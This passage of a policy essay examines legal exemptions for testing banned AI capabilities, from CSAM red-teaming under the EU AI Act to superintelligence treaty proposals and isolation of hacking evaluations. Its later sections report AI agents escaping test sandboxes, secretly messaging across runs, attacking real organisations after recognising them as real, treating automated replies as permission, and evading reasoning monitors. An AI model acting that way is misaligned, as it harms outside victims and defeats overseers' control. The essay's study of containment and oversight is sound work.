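| Fine-tunes a copy on lawful data to find the most it can do | Outside the Act | No offence until the copy produces an image |
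| Releases the model without adequate safeguards | Prohibited | Not an offence by itself |
| Tests the released model for CSAM | Allowed if German law provides a defence | Possession, unless the exception applies |

The company's position depends almost entirely on whether red-teaming is a professional duty. One can reasonably argue that it is, because the AI Act requires providers to have safeguards that demonstrably work, and EU lawmakers have described red-teaming as a legitimate activity. A prosecutor could reply that the Act requires safeguards but doesn't require anyone to generate CSAM, and that the company could have tested with lawful substitutes first.

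Another difficulty is that the exception covers possessing images and giving other people access to them, but doesn't expressly cover producing an image to show to someone. Although a court would probably not convict an engineer because of that gap, a company lawyer would notice it.

An agreement with a public authority would be safer than relying on professional duty. The company would then need official approval before starting, much as in Britain, even though the AI Act does not restrict the test. If it also had engineers in Paris or Warsaw, it would have to do the same under French or Polish law.

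### Bans on release compared with bans on making

A ban on releasing a system restricts researchers much less than a ban on making one. Under a release ban, a laboratory can train the unfiltered model it needs for comparison, keep a version without safeguards, and retrain a repaired model to see whether the capability returns. This also protects people whom no government would think to authorise, such as a student with a new method. When the output is legal to possess, as with a manipulative chatbot, testers need little legal protection beyond this.

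Article 5 doesn't require a developer to tell anyone that an unreleased model exists or to store it securely. A company could keep a working nudification model on its servers indefinitely. If an employee copied and published the weights, the ban would apply to the employee, but only after other people could download the model.

Openly published models have a similar problem, because nobody can recall weights from thousands of private computers. Under Recital 12, what a provider can reasonably correct therefore depends on how it released the system. So the ban on release is mainly useful before publication, when the provider can still fix the model.

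How much this weakness matters depends on when a system causes harm. A manipulative chatbot harms nobody while it stays in a laboratory, so the law can sensibly intervene at release. A CSAM generator can cause harm when one person runs it at home, and the AI Act's duties on users don't apply to purely personal activity. If a model could do serious damage the first time someone ran or stole it, a ban on release would come too late. The ban on putting a system into service helps a little, because it covers a company's internal use, but a company could describe months of internal use as testing.

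The EU has also found a ban on release hard to enforce. UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect* reports, citing Politico, that the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation found nine of the ten most popular nudification websites in the EU still accessible on the ban's first day. Austria, Belgium and Croatia hadn't appointed the regulators that the Act requires. These problems aren't a reason to ban making the systems, because authorities that struggle to remove a public website would find it even harder to discover a model on a private server.

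With the revised directive, the EU would have both kinds of ban for CSAM. Making a system intended to generate it would be a criminal offence, and a product rule would cover general models with poor safeguards. This division is sensible because few people have an innocent reason to build a dedicated CSAM generator. Some researchers do, because they want to check that a removal method works on the real capability. An exemption for hotlines wouldn't cover them, so they would need a defence in the criminal law of every member state where they worked.

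## Would a ban on superintelligence need a testing exemption?

Campaigners against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, believe that a ban on release would come too late to prevent disaster, so their proposals restrict training and sometimes possession. Those restrictions would also apply to anyone who wants to test for dangerous capabilities.

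*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the most detailed of these proposals, a draft treaty. The draft comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades. The paper defines superintelligence as any AI capable enough that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Testers can't check for that by asking a model to do it, so they can only measure abilities that might contribute, such as breaking into computers or persuading strangers, and estimate what the model could achieve by combining them.

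Testing a superintelligence may itself be dangerous. A model that fails a test of whether it will escape may have copied itself elsewhere before anyone reads the result. When an image model fails a test for CSAM, it produces an illegal file, which the tester can delete. Because developers can contain each of these failures, they can run thousands of trials to estimate how often the image model fails, but they can't test for escape this way if a single failure might be irreversible.

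### Can engineers remove a broad ability?

Filtering and unlearning both depend on separating unwanted material from everything else. O'Brien and colleagues could filter dual-use biology because it appears in particular documents with recognisable terms. Planning is not confined to a similar set of documents. Novels, company histories, computer code and repair manuals all involve it, and a model trained without them would be of little use.

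Researchers also judge a removal method by whether the model stays good at unrelated subjects, but almost every subject involves general reasoning. The removal experiments described earlier all targeted fields such as medicine, virology and cybersecurity rather than general reasoning, so they provide little evidence about whether engineers could make a superintelligent model safe by removing some of its capabilities.

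The ability to escape from a computer system is an intermediate case. *A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan to prevent superintelligence for 20 years, would bar AIs capable of breaking out of their environment. *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a short policy brief from the campaign group ControlAI, would similarly forbid systems that can get out of their assigned environment or reach outside networks, even with permission, if the regulator considers the degree or scope of access unsafe.

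To escape, a model would need to write code, understand networks and find mistakes in software. Companies want the same skills in a model that maintains or protects their computers. Engineers could remove some specialist knowledge, as Roland and colleagues did when they put cybersecurity into a detachable module, but a model that programs well might relearn some of it from technical manuals. Whether a model can escape also depends on its environment. A model that can't escape a carefully built test system might easily escape a badly configured one, so testing it in one environment can't establish that it lacks the ability.

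In his essay *Keep the Future Human*, Anthony Aguirre instead suggests forbidding systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and allowing many that lack at least one of these. AlphaGo, for example, is highly capable at the board game Go but lacks generality. Under this approach, a developer with a dangerous system could remove one of the three properties, for instance by reducing the system's autonomy, without having to delete any knowledge.

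Removing a model's tools and internet access is easy to do but also easy to reverse, so the fix would last only while a careful owner controlled the weights. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that small developers tend to connect newly available AIs to every tool they can. If a model's general ability is the problem, the only dependable remedy at present is probably to destroy the weights and go back to a weaker model.

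### What the draft treaty allows

The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues limits the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. They would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before training it.

Countries would ban any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less computation than developers used to train models near the state of the art in August 2025. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

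Under the treaty, people could keep running existing models, including the 50 to 100 that already exceeded the upper limit in mid-2025. Many of these models have public weights, so a ban on using them would be unenforceable. But nobody could train an existing model further with more than 10²³ FLOP. The treaty's definition of training includes fine-tuning, so fine-tuning a model to elicit its capabilities would count towards the limits, as would relearning tests.

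Most such tests would fall well below the compute threshold for approval. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token. On that estimate, the longest relearning attack in *Deep Ignorance* used about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly one eight-hundredth of the threshold. The same attack on a model with a trillion parameters would still not need approval.

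The limits would affect removal more than testing. By the same estimate, training each of O'Brien and colleagues' main models from scratch took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, so the inspectors would have had to approve both the filtered models and the unfiltered model used for comparison. A new removal method that changed how a model was trained would first have to be added to the approved list. For models above the upper limit, developers could try unlearning, but they couldn't train a filtered replacement of the same size without an exception. The treaty would therefore make filtering, the removal method with better evidence, hardest to use on the models that most need it.

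Under Article IV, the treaty's technical body could authorise "specific carveouts for activities such as safety evaluations", as well as for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other activities that its Director-General "deemed safe". These exceptions could allow training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP under the body's oversight. The United States and China could each veto an exception.

This exception is a licence with few stated conditions. The treaty doesn't require isolation, a limit on copies or destruction of the model after the test. The words "deemed safe" are also awkward for safety evaluations, which people run on a large new model because they don't know whether it is safe. The exception applies only to the limits on training. Article I separately forbids developing superintelligence "by any means", with no exception.

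Good intentions would hardly protect a tester without approval, because Article II treats unauthorised development beyond the limits as an attempt to create superintelligence. Other countries could respond with sanctions or sabotage, or with military strikes as a last resort.

The treaty also restricts research that would materially advance AI towards superintelligence or make violations harder to detect. Research on removing capabilities should usually fall outside this restriction, but research on elicitation might not. Scher and colleagues say the restriction would need to cover improvements in training and in how people run finished models. They also point out that a new prompting method could make an old model perform much better on a critical test. A researcher who found such a method would improve safety testing but also make existing models more capable.

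### Two stricter proposals

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposed the same limit of 10²⁴ FLOP but applied it to "development, deployment, transfer, possession and use", with no exception for developers or outside testers. Far fewer models exceeded the limit then than do now. If countries adopted the treaty today, a university that had downloaded a large public model to look for dangerous capabilities would have to delete it.

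Under Miotti's proposed treaty, countries would negotiate to create an international agency, whose tasks would include research into controlling "highly powerful" AI. The treaty doesn't specify whether the agency could build or hold a model above the limit, but without one the agency could do little of this research.

ControlAI's brief proposes a national regulator that would license training above 10²⁵ FLOP and enforce four prohibitions on models of any size. The regulator would prohibit superintelligent AI, models that can escape, AIs that improve other AIs, and "unbounded" AIs, meaning those without a safety case (a robust argument that the system won't use its dangerous capabilities). The brief mentions no exemption for testing.

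Two of these prohibitions could obstruct safety work. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to list the terms for their filter, which might count as using one AI to improve another. The rule on safety cases is circular if regulators apply it strictly, because developers usually need test results to make the case, and they can't test a system they aren't allowed to develop. Regulators could avoid this by licensing training in stages and asking for a stronger case at each stage.

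In a discussion of *A Narrow Path*, a defender of the plan said that its ban on AIs improving AIs is narrower than it sounds, because it covers only "found systems", which a computer finds by mathematical optimisation, and not software that people write. A reader replied that nearly every useful AI system today, including ChatGPT, is a found system. The reader is right about current models, so the definition wouldn't exempt most of the models that safety researchers want to improve.

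| | Scher and colleagues | Miotti | ControlAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main prohibition | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Making, holding or using a system above 10²⁴ FLOP | Four capabilities or types of system, at any size |
| Existing models above the limit | People may run them and train them a little further | Possession becomes illegal | Not mentioned |
| Exception for testing | Case by case, even above the limit | None for developers; an agency would do research | None stated |
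| Dangerous capability found by accident | Officials may pause the training run | Developers must report it | Regulator may delete the system |

### Should anyone train above the limit in order to test?

Scher and colleagues give the best argument for allowing no exemption, although their own treaty has one. They think countries must stop before anyone trains a dangerous system, because nobody can reliably predict which training run will produce one. Once such a system exists, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train new ones. Inspectors can tell training from ordinary use fairly well, partly because training needs much faster connections between chips. They have a much harder time checking that an existing model isn't doing something dangerous, such as research towards superintelligence.

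An exemption would also make cheating easier. Training a large model for a safety test takes the same chips, data and methods as training one for sale, so inspectors would have to judge a country's motive, which they would not need to do under a fixed limit with no exemption. The United States and China would each have reason to suspect that the other's safety programme was a disguised attempt to get ahead.

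The main reply is that a limit on computation doesn't reliably limit capability. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. They want to restrict research partly to stop this trend. If the restrictions failed, then after four years a training run at the limit could match one that needs 81 times as much computation today. Dangerous models could then appear below the limit, and somebody would have to test for them. Article XIII of the treaty provides for this by letting the technical body test models trained within the limits and use the results to revise the thresholds.

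Existing models need testing too. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that the models available then didn't obviously seem able to speed up the creation of superintelligence much. A year later, OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model after finding "critical" cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *AI agents have a history of escaping tests* (2026). A ban that started now would begin with more capable models already in use than in August 2025.

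These replies support testing models that already exist or that someone may lawfully train, but not creating a more powerful model in order to test it. A country could therefore allow extensive testing and still refuse every request to train above the limit.

### Testing under supervision and in isolation

Supporters of a wider exemption want an official body to build or hold systems above the limit and study them in an isolated environment. This body would have no product to sell and could destroy each model after testing. If a secret project later produced a similar system, governments would already know something about how it behaved. Without this work, people who broke the ban might learn how such systems fail before governments did.

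The main reply, from Yudkowsky and Soares's website, is that a fully isolated AI is "safe but useless". Burying the computers in concrete would keep people safe, but nobody would learn or gain anything. If the AI may instead speak only to one person, Alice, who uses its advice to build new technology, she will have to carry out steps she doesn't understand, so the AI can affect the world through her. Yudkowsky also reports winning a bet by playing an AI and persuading his guard to let him out.

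The argument is strong against using an isolated superintelligence as an inventor, but weaker against testing one. A tester doesn't need designs for new machines. A simple program could give the model a fixed set of tasks, mark its answers and release only the scores, so that Alice never reads what the model writes. This would remove most of the model's opportunities to influence people.

Isolating the model wouldn't remove all the risks of testing, because officials would use the scores to decide what to do with it. A model that recognised the test and whose goal was to be released could give the answers its examiners hoped to see. Isolation might therefore protect the outside world during the test without making the results trustworthy. Testing would be most useful for finding dangerous capabilities, because a success is good evidence that the model has the capability, whereas a failure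 might be deliberate.

Developers might also fail to isolate their systems as well as this proposal requires. Yudkowsky and Soares point out on their website that companies train AIs on computers connected to the internet, and Axios reports that agents at several companies have escaped their test environments. These are reasons to demand much better isolation, but also reasons not to rely on isolation for a system whose escape nobody could reverse.

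An exemption for training above the limit is much riskier than one for testing existing models, because the tester has to create the dangerous system first. That system might do harm during training, before the planned tests begin.

### What if a developer finds the capability by accident?

A developer could stay within every limit and still train a model with a prohibited capability. If a ban on possession punished the developer for this, the developer would have a reason to hide the discovery. The law could instead require whoever finds the capability to report it, isolate the model, and then either remove the capability or destroy the model.

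Each of the three proposals contains part of this duty. Miotti would require developers to share "insights about dangerous capabilities", but doesn't protect them from punishment. ControlAI would let the regulator delete the system. Scher and colleagues would let officials pause a training run if monitoring revealed worrying capabilities or behaviour. They would also require countries to halt and report any run they discovered above the limits, and to set up a secure system for reporting and containing "inadvertent discoveries" that count as restricted research.

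That last provision seems to be mainly about knowledge, such as a much cheaper training method. Engineers can't delete knowledge the way they can delete a model, so containing a discovery of this kind means stopping people from publishing or using it, rather than securing weights.

Suppose a company is halfway through an approved training run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP and finds that its model can escape from the test computer. Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, officials could stop the run, demand saved copies of the model, and let training resume when they judged it safe. But the treaty has no rules on who may run the saved copies to confirm the finding, whether the company may try to remove the ability, or when the copies must be destroyed.

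Destroying the model is probably the best default, because a broad ability is so hard to remove. But other companies may be using similar methods, and officials could warn them only if they knew roughly how the capability arose. To find out, somebody would need permission to keep the model briefly and run a few tests on it. So even a rule that normally requires destruction needs a small testing exemption. A rule that allowed removing the capability instead would need a larger one, to cover tests of whether the removal worked.

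The duty to report should also begin when a company discovers a dangerous capability, even if it has caused no harm. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes a case that falls outside EU reporting rules because it caused no physical damage. The European Commission's guidelines fill part of this gap by including serious cybersecurity breaches, but a company that discovers a dangerous capability in its laboratory may not have had a breach.

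The main objection to a duty to report is that companies may test less if reporting means losing an expensive model. But if reporting brings immunity, a company could deliberately train a model as close to the prohibited capability as possible, cross the line, and call it an accident. It would help to let staff who report promptly escape prosecution, while the company loses the model whatever its intentions. Scher and colleagues propose protecting people who report violations in good faith from retaliation, including criminal charges, but it is unclear whether this covers an engineer who reports her own mistake.

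Once a company has published the weights, it can still warn people about a capability, but it can't isolate or destroy the model.

### What evidence could end the ban?

Scher and colleagues quote a statement on superintelligence that tens of thousands of people, including researchers and public figures, signed in late 2025. It called for a prohibition until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably". Similarly, under Miotti's treaty, the agency could lift the limit if it had "compelling evidence" that it could safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence.

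Engineers usually show that a machine is safe by building one and testing it. Under a ban on superintelligence, they would need to show that it was safe before anyone built it. Building one to test it would create the danger the ban is meant to prevent.

Mathematical proof could in principle avoid this problem, because people can check a proof before building anything. In an appendix to *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre suggests that an international agency could raise its limit on computation at "the level of provable safety guarantees". Nobody knows how to give such a guarantee for current models, whose workings Scher and colleagues call "effectively opaque". It might be possible for systems designed from the start to be understandable. The last phase of *A Narrow Path* calls for this kind of engineering and for a science of measuring intelligence. A proof would still cover only the property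 that somebody specified, and scientists who accepted every step could disagree about whether that property amounted to safety.

Researchers could also build a record of success with weaker systems. Scher and colleagues suggest the halt might end after alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, had been solving problems for years. For example, researchers could study models trained with 10²² FLOP, predict how one trained with 10²³ would behave, and then train it and check. The treaty allows this with approval. If independent teams kept making correct predictions, including about failures nobody had seen before, scientists would have good reason to trust their methods for models somewhat larger than any tested.

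Test results from weaker models would be less reliable for predicting how far more capable models behave. In experiments that removed capabilities from models, a removed capability was sometimes easier to restore in larger models and sometimes harder. Superintelligence would be a much bigger jump than any in those experiments.

Scher and colleagues also expect the hardest alignment problems to appear only in systems so capable that people could not recover from a failure. If they are right, researchers could succeed every time with weaker systems and still miss the problems that matter most. This is one of their best arguments for a ban, but it also makes it difficult to say what could justify lifting one, because the more superintelligence differs from weaker systems, the less anyone can learn about it while obeying the ban. But if weaker systems are a poor guide, nobody has good evidence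 for building superintelligence either.

Raising the limit gradually would reduce the difficulty. An international agency could raise it slightly, train one model in isolation, study it for a year or more, and then decide whether to continue. Scientists would have to agree only that the next step was safe, which is much easier to judge than whether superintelligence is safe. Scher and colleagues list a cautious, globally monitored development project among the possible conditions for lifting the restrictions they propose. Each step above the old limit would need an exemption or a formal change to the limit.

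This works if danger increases gradually. It could fail if a model became good enough at AI research to improve itself or its successors quickly. Scher and colleagues fear that such improvement could produce superhuman AI within months or a few years. The agency would have to keep its steps small, forbid the model from doing AI research, and detect this research ability before the model could make much use of it.

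People would also have to agree on what counts as a consensus. In a 2023 survey cited by Scher and colleagues, 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. If nearly all experts had to agree, a small minority could keep the ban in place indefinitely. If a simple majority were enough, governments might lift the ban while thousands of researchers still saw a serious chance of disaster.

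Scher and colleagues would accept a very long halt because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction intolerable. They acknowledge that it would mean giving up beneficial uses of more capable AI. Someone who thinks the risk is far smaller would find that loss harder to accept, especially under a law that would end the ban once the evidence was good enough but prohibited the experiments that could provide it.

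## How well does isolated testing contain the danger?

Isolation works well when a test produces a file that does nothing until somebody moves it, but much less well when the model can act on other computers. In 2026, models being tested for hacking skills broke into the systems of several organisations unconnected to the tests.

### What has to stay inside

Testing an image generator for CSAM can leave behind illegal images and sometimes a fine-tuned copy of the model that can make more. The generator doesn't need the internet, so engineers can run it on a machine with no network connection. The remaining risks mostly involve staff, who might copy the images or have to look at them. Software can sort most of the output, so people check only a sample and the doubtful cases.

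Dangerous knowledge is harder to contain because testers can remember what they read. Automatic marking means fewer people see the answers, but an expert will usually have to check some of them. The weights need even closer protection because a thief who copied them could ask the model anything, and the version under test often has no safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes cutting the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights, and blocking outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default.

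Protection can also lapse without theft. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's filters against help with biological weapons didn't cover the contractor chats for eleven months, until April 2026.

A hacking test has to let the model issue commands. The model usually runs on its developer's servers and sends the commands to a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that carries them out. Even a sealed sandbox therefore needs a connection to the model. If any other route is open, the model may reach real computers and do damage before anyone notices. OpenAI says that safeguards for a model as skilled as Astra must cover unauthorised actions by the model as well as misuse by people, both during development and before release.

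| Measure | Illegal images | Dangerous knowledge | Autonomous hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside network | Stops files leaving electronically | Stops transcripts and weights leaving electronically | Stops attacks on real computers |
| Separate hardware | Keeps illegal files off ordinary work machines | Keeps weights away from most staff | Protects the company's own systems |
| Custody of weights | Matters most for fine-tuned copies | Essential | Essential, because a thief would gain a hacking tool |
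| Limited staff access | Reduces copying and distress | Reduces the number of people who learn the secret | Reduces theft but doesn't restrain the model |
| Logging | Records who viewed or copied an image | Records who asked for what | Prevents harm only if someone reads the log in time |
| Deletion | Removes most of the remaining risk | Can't erase what people remember | Can't undo an attack |

### How tests reached real organisations

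Isolation failed in OpenAI's case. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI was running internal hacking tests in July on several models with reduced safeguards. The models were not supposed to have internet access, but they gained it by exploiting flaws that OpenAI hadn't known about. Starting on 11 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained credentials for its messaging system and a limited amount of private data. They also took control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters and an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company.

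The models attacked Hugging Face, without being told to, while looking for answers to the test. The test contained 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that the agents (copies of the models working on separate tasks) discussed with one another. The agents were meant to work alone, but they found a way to leave messages and share what they had discovered. Testers therefore have to isolate each run from the others as well as from the outside world.

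Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. One of the company's teams noticed forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July didn't grasp how much the agents were communicating. Testing resumed after repairs. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own monitoring raised an alarm. OpenAI later commissioned an outside review from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, but Fortune (2026) reports that it asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July, a period that excludes the warnings in May.

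OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July, and two days later Anthropic began checking its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had broken into a real organisation, the earliest in April. The test environment, which belonged to an outside company, Irregular, was misconfigured. A misunderstanding between the two companies had left it connected to the internet, although the models' instructions said they had no internet access.

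Three organisations suffered break-ins:

- Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials from one organisation and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In all four runs, the model's written reasoning eventually recognised that the system was real, but it continued.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from it to get further into that company's systems.
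- An unreleased research model broke into an application belonging to another organisation, then stopped after concluding that the target was real.

Six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is a small share, but developers run these tests many thousands of times, and one bad run can harm an outsider. Detection was also poor. The two organisations that Anthropic reached first hadn't noticed the break-ins, and Anthropic had missed the earliest for about three months. The Office of Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the break-ins.

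The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave models internet access in its hacking tests. On 4 August, it reported that agents in these tests had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the incidents, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. OpenAI says AISI wanted agents to be able to download tools and work more like human attackers. The agents had permission to attack only a simulated network, but AISI hadn't told them how they could use the internet. According to SecurityBrief UK, AISI worked with GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to remove what an agent had left there and notify affected users.

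The programmer Simon Willison was surprised that AISI had run the tests without network isolation. Because AISI had also switched off the filters against hacking, he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising", which seems reasonable. The episode weakens the assumption that a government laboratory will be more careful than a company.

These cases needed different remedies. OpenAI needed a stronger barrier and a faster response to warnings, Anthropic needed someone to check that the barrier existed, and AISI needed to decide whether its test justified a live connection. A law that required only an "isolated environment" would have ruled out AISI's test. Anthropic would have broken the law without knowing it, and OpenAI could have argued that it had complied until the isolation failed.

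In September, Australia's prime minister confirmed that an OpenAI agent had broken into the country's Medicare statistics portal and accessed non-public files. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) lists the break-in among incidents that occurred while companies were testing AI systems.

### What the testers changed

Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests on 23 July, the day its review began. By 31 August it had resumed its own tests and those run by outside partners, with new rules for the partners. Their sandboxes must have no internet access by default, and they must verify this before every evaluation. They must also check that each task has a solution, state what is out of bounds, and run a monitor that can end a test as soon as a model breaks the rules.

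Anthropic also wants partners to have the model try to escape before the real tests begin, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second sandbox. This is a sensible way to test for escape when we could recover from a single escape, but it wouldn't be enough for a superintelligence that might defeat both sandboxes.

In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. By the end of August, it also blamed the models' willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. In a later assessment, it acknowledged that its checks before release hadn't revealed misalignment this severe. Good behavior in earlier tests is therefore not enough reason for testers to relax the isolation.

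OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, on its latest models intended for release. On 26 August its largest planned run was still on hold, but some research was slowly resuming with stronger isolation and tighter control of weights. OpenAI now requires software to monitor the written reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in tests or reinforcement learning. After the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false. An agent can do a lot in half an hour, and the company says it eventually wants shutdown to be automatic in severe cases.

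OpenAI says its current monitor would have caught the relevant activity more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face. But it also reports, in its safety overview for Astra, that models of that class could evade such monitors under adversarial conditions, mostly when testers instructed them to. Monitoring is therefore a useful second line of defence but can't replace a sealed network.

AISI tightened its rules on internet access and added live monitoring. It also began reviewing its tests so that containment wouldn't depend on a model behaving safely, SecurityBrief UK reports.

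There is some evidence that good isolation works. Anthropic reviewed recent internal tests run in sandboxes and found none in which a model had broken out of the sandbox to reach outside resources. Models had exploited set-up mistakes, but had not compromised anything outside. The review was not independent, however, and the models Anthropic tests next year will probably be better at escaping.

### Learning from simulated targets

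In September, AISI showed how much testers can learn without putting a real organisation at risk. It switched off the hacking filters on three OpenAI models and placed them in a simulation that included imitation internet targets. GPT-6 Astra carried out a complete attack on software outside the permitted scope in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security. Astra still occasionally attacked the simulated internet targets after AISI rewrote the instructions to make clear that only the listed local systems were in scope.

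AISI could let each attack run to the end because nobody could get hurt. It found that Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had reasoned that the reply was probably automated. With a real target, a responsible tester would have had to stop the run before learning this.

Anthropic used an even more artificial set-up to study the causes of such behaviour. It deliberately trained a model in 80 flawed environments where cheating could earn rewards. It then had another language model invent the results of the trained model's commands, so that none ran on a real system. The trained model tended to break out of its imaginary sandbox and attack imaginary companies. The same model before this training and several public Claude models misbehaved less.

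The main weakness of simulation is that a model may notice it and behave differently. AISI calls this the chief limitation of its Astra results. In April, it had already described an agent in one of its sandboxes that identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and pieced together some of its research history. A model that recognises a simulation might behave better than usual because it suspects a test, or worse because it concludes that nobody can get hurt. Mythos 5 behaved worse for the second reason while on the real internet, which it had persuaded itself was fake.

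A simulation contains only the opportunities for failure that its designers include. AISI based its Astra tests partly on earlier incidents, and it says finding kinds of failure no model has yet shown remains an open problem.

Simulation is better for measuring skill. On 1 December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, an imitation company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the network and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. AISI regards these results as a minimum estimate of the two Astra models' ability.

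The result doesn't show that the AI models could break into any well-defended company. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) notes that the network was small and had no real users, no cloud services and no security staff responding to the attack. One important protection was switched off because it didn't work well in the simulation.

AISI also made a configuration mistake that gave the models more initial access than intended. This time the internet was off, as AISI confirms in a statement quoted in Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The mistake made the results harder to interpret but didn't expose anyone outside. Testers will keep making mistakes like this, so they need a second barrier that holds when they do.

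### Who should pay when a test harms an outsider?

The state can permit a tester to work with a banned capability, but a company whose servers the model attacks hasn't agreed to anything. Britain's planned testing defence would cover only listed offences, which concern abusive and intimate material, not hacking. A defence to a criminal charge also doesn't normally prevent the victim from suing for damages.

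Criminal law may not help the victim much. Hacking offences usually require intent to gain unauthorised access, and testers who thought the model was in a sealed environment didn't intend it to break into Hugging Face. Blaine Dillingham points out in *Control Failure* that the incident happened during internal testing, a stage of AI development that almost no law covers. He is referring to AI regulation, and the victim may still be able to bring an ordinary claim for damages.

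A victim who sues for negligence normally has to prove that the tester failed to take reasonable care. The warnings OpenAI missed would help the victim do so, as would Anthropic's failure to check for an open connection. But a tester whose model escaped through a flaw nobody could have found might owe nothing, however much damage the model caused. The victim would also need the tester's logs to prove what had happened, and might never learn that there had been a test.

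Strict liability, under which the tester pays even if it took every reasonable precaution, would be fairer for hacking tests. The tester chose to run a dangerous model without its usual safeguards, while the victim had no say and may not have known about the attack. Of the two, only the tester can improve the isolation. The tester might argue that the victim's security was poor, and Anthropic says that its models used only basic techniques. Having a weak password doesn't mean the victim agreed to be part of an experiment, though a court could reduce the damages if the victim was seriously careless.

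The main objection to strict liability is that it would discourage testing. A charity or university might stop testing altogether, and a company might decide that releasing an untested model was cheaper than risking an accident in the laboratory. Companies would have even more reason to skip testing if the law imposed strict liability for harm during tests but not for the same harm after release, so the law should treat both alike. A government that wants charities to test could agree to cover their losses, except where they had ignored the conditions of their permission.

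Several organisations may share responsibility for one test. Anthropic wrote the instructions and supplied the model, Irregular supplied the environment, and each misunderstood what the other had done. A victim outside the test shouldn't have to work out which company was more at fault, so the law could let them recover the full amount from either and leave the two to divide the cost under their contract. If a government body controls the environment and decides to connect it to the internet, as AISI did, the government should pay first. It could then recover part of the cost from a developer that had concealed what it knew about the model.

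Liability works less well for the other capabilities. If someone leaks an abuse image of an identifiable child, the child has a clear claim against that person, but damages won't remove the copies. If dangerous knowledge leaks from a laboratory and someone uses it years later, the victims may be unable to prove where the attacker learned it. Lawmakers would then have to rely more on preventing the leak.

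Even for hacking tests, a tester can pay damages only up to what it owns. Dillingham mentions proposals to make AI companies pay insurance premiums based on audits of their risks, as in the nuclear industry. Compulsory insurance would help compensate people harmed by a small tester, and it would give the insurer a reason to check the network's security before the test. But no insurer could cover a test that might cause a catastrophe, and a government that permitted one would leave the public to bear most of the loss.

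## How have similar exemptions in weapons and whaling treaties been used?

AI testing exemptions are too new to have a track record, but governments have written similar exceptions into other bans since the 1940s. The treaties on landmines, chemical weapons, biological weapons and whaling each permit some of the conduct they otherwise forbid, for purposes such as training, defence and research. The World Health Organization (WHO) has a similar arrangement for the last stocks of smallpox virus, but it is based on votes by member countries rather than a treaty.

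### Landmines kept for training

The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids countries to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. Members must destroy their stockpiles within four years, according to ICBL-CMC's *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025), the yearly report of an international campaign against mines. Article 3 lets a country keep some mines to train people to detect, clear and destroy them, and to develop better ways of doing so, but only the minimum number "absolutely necessary".

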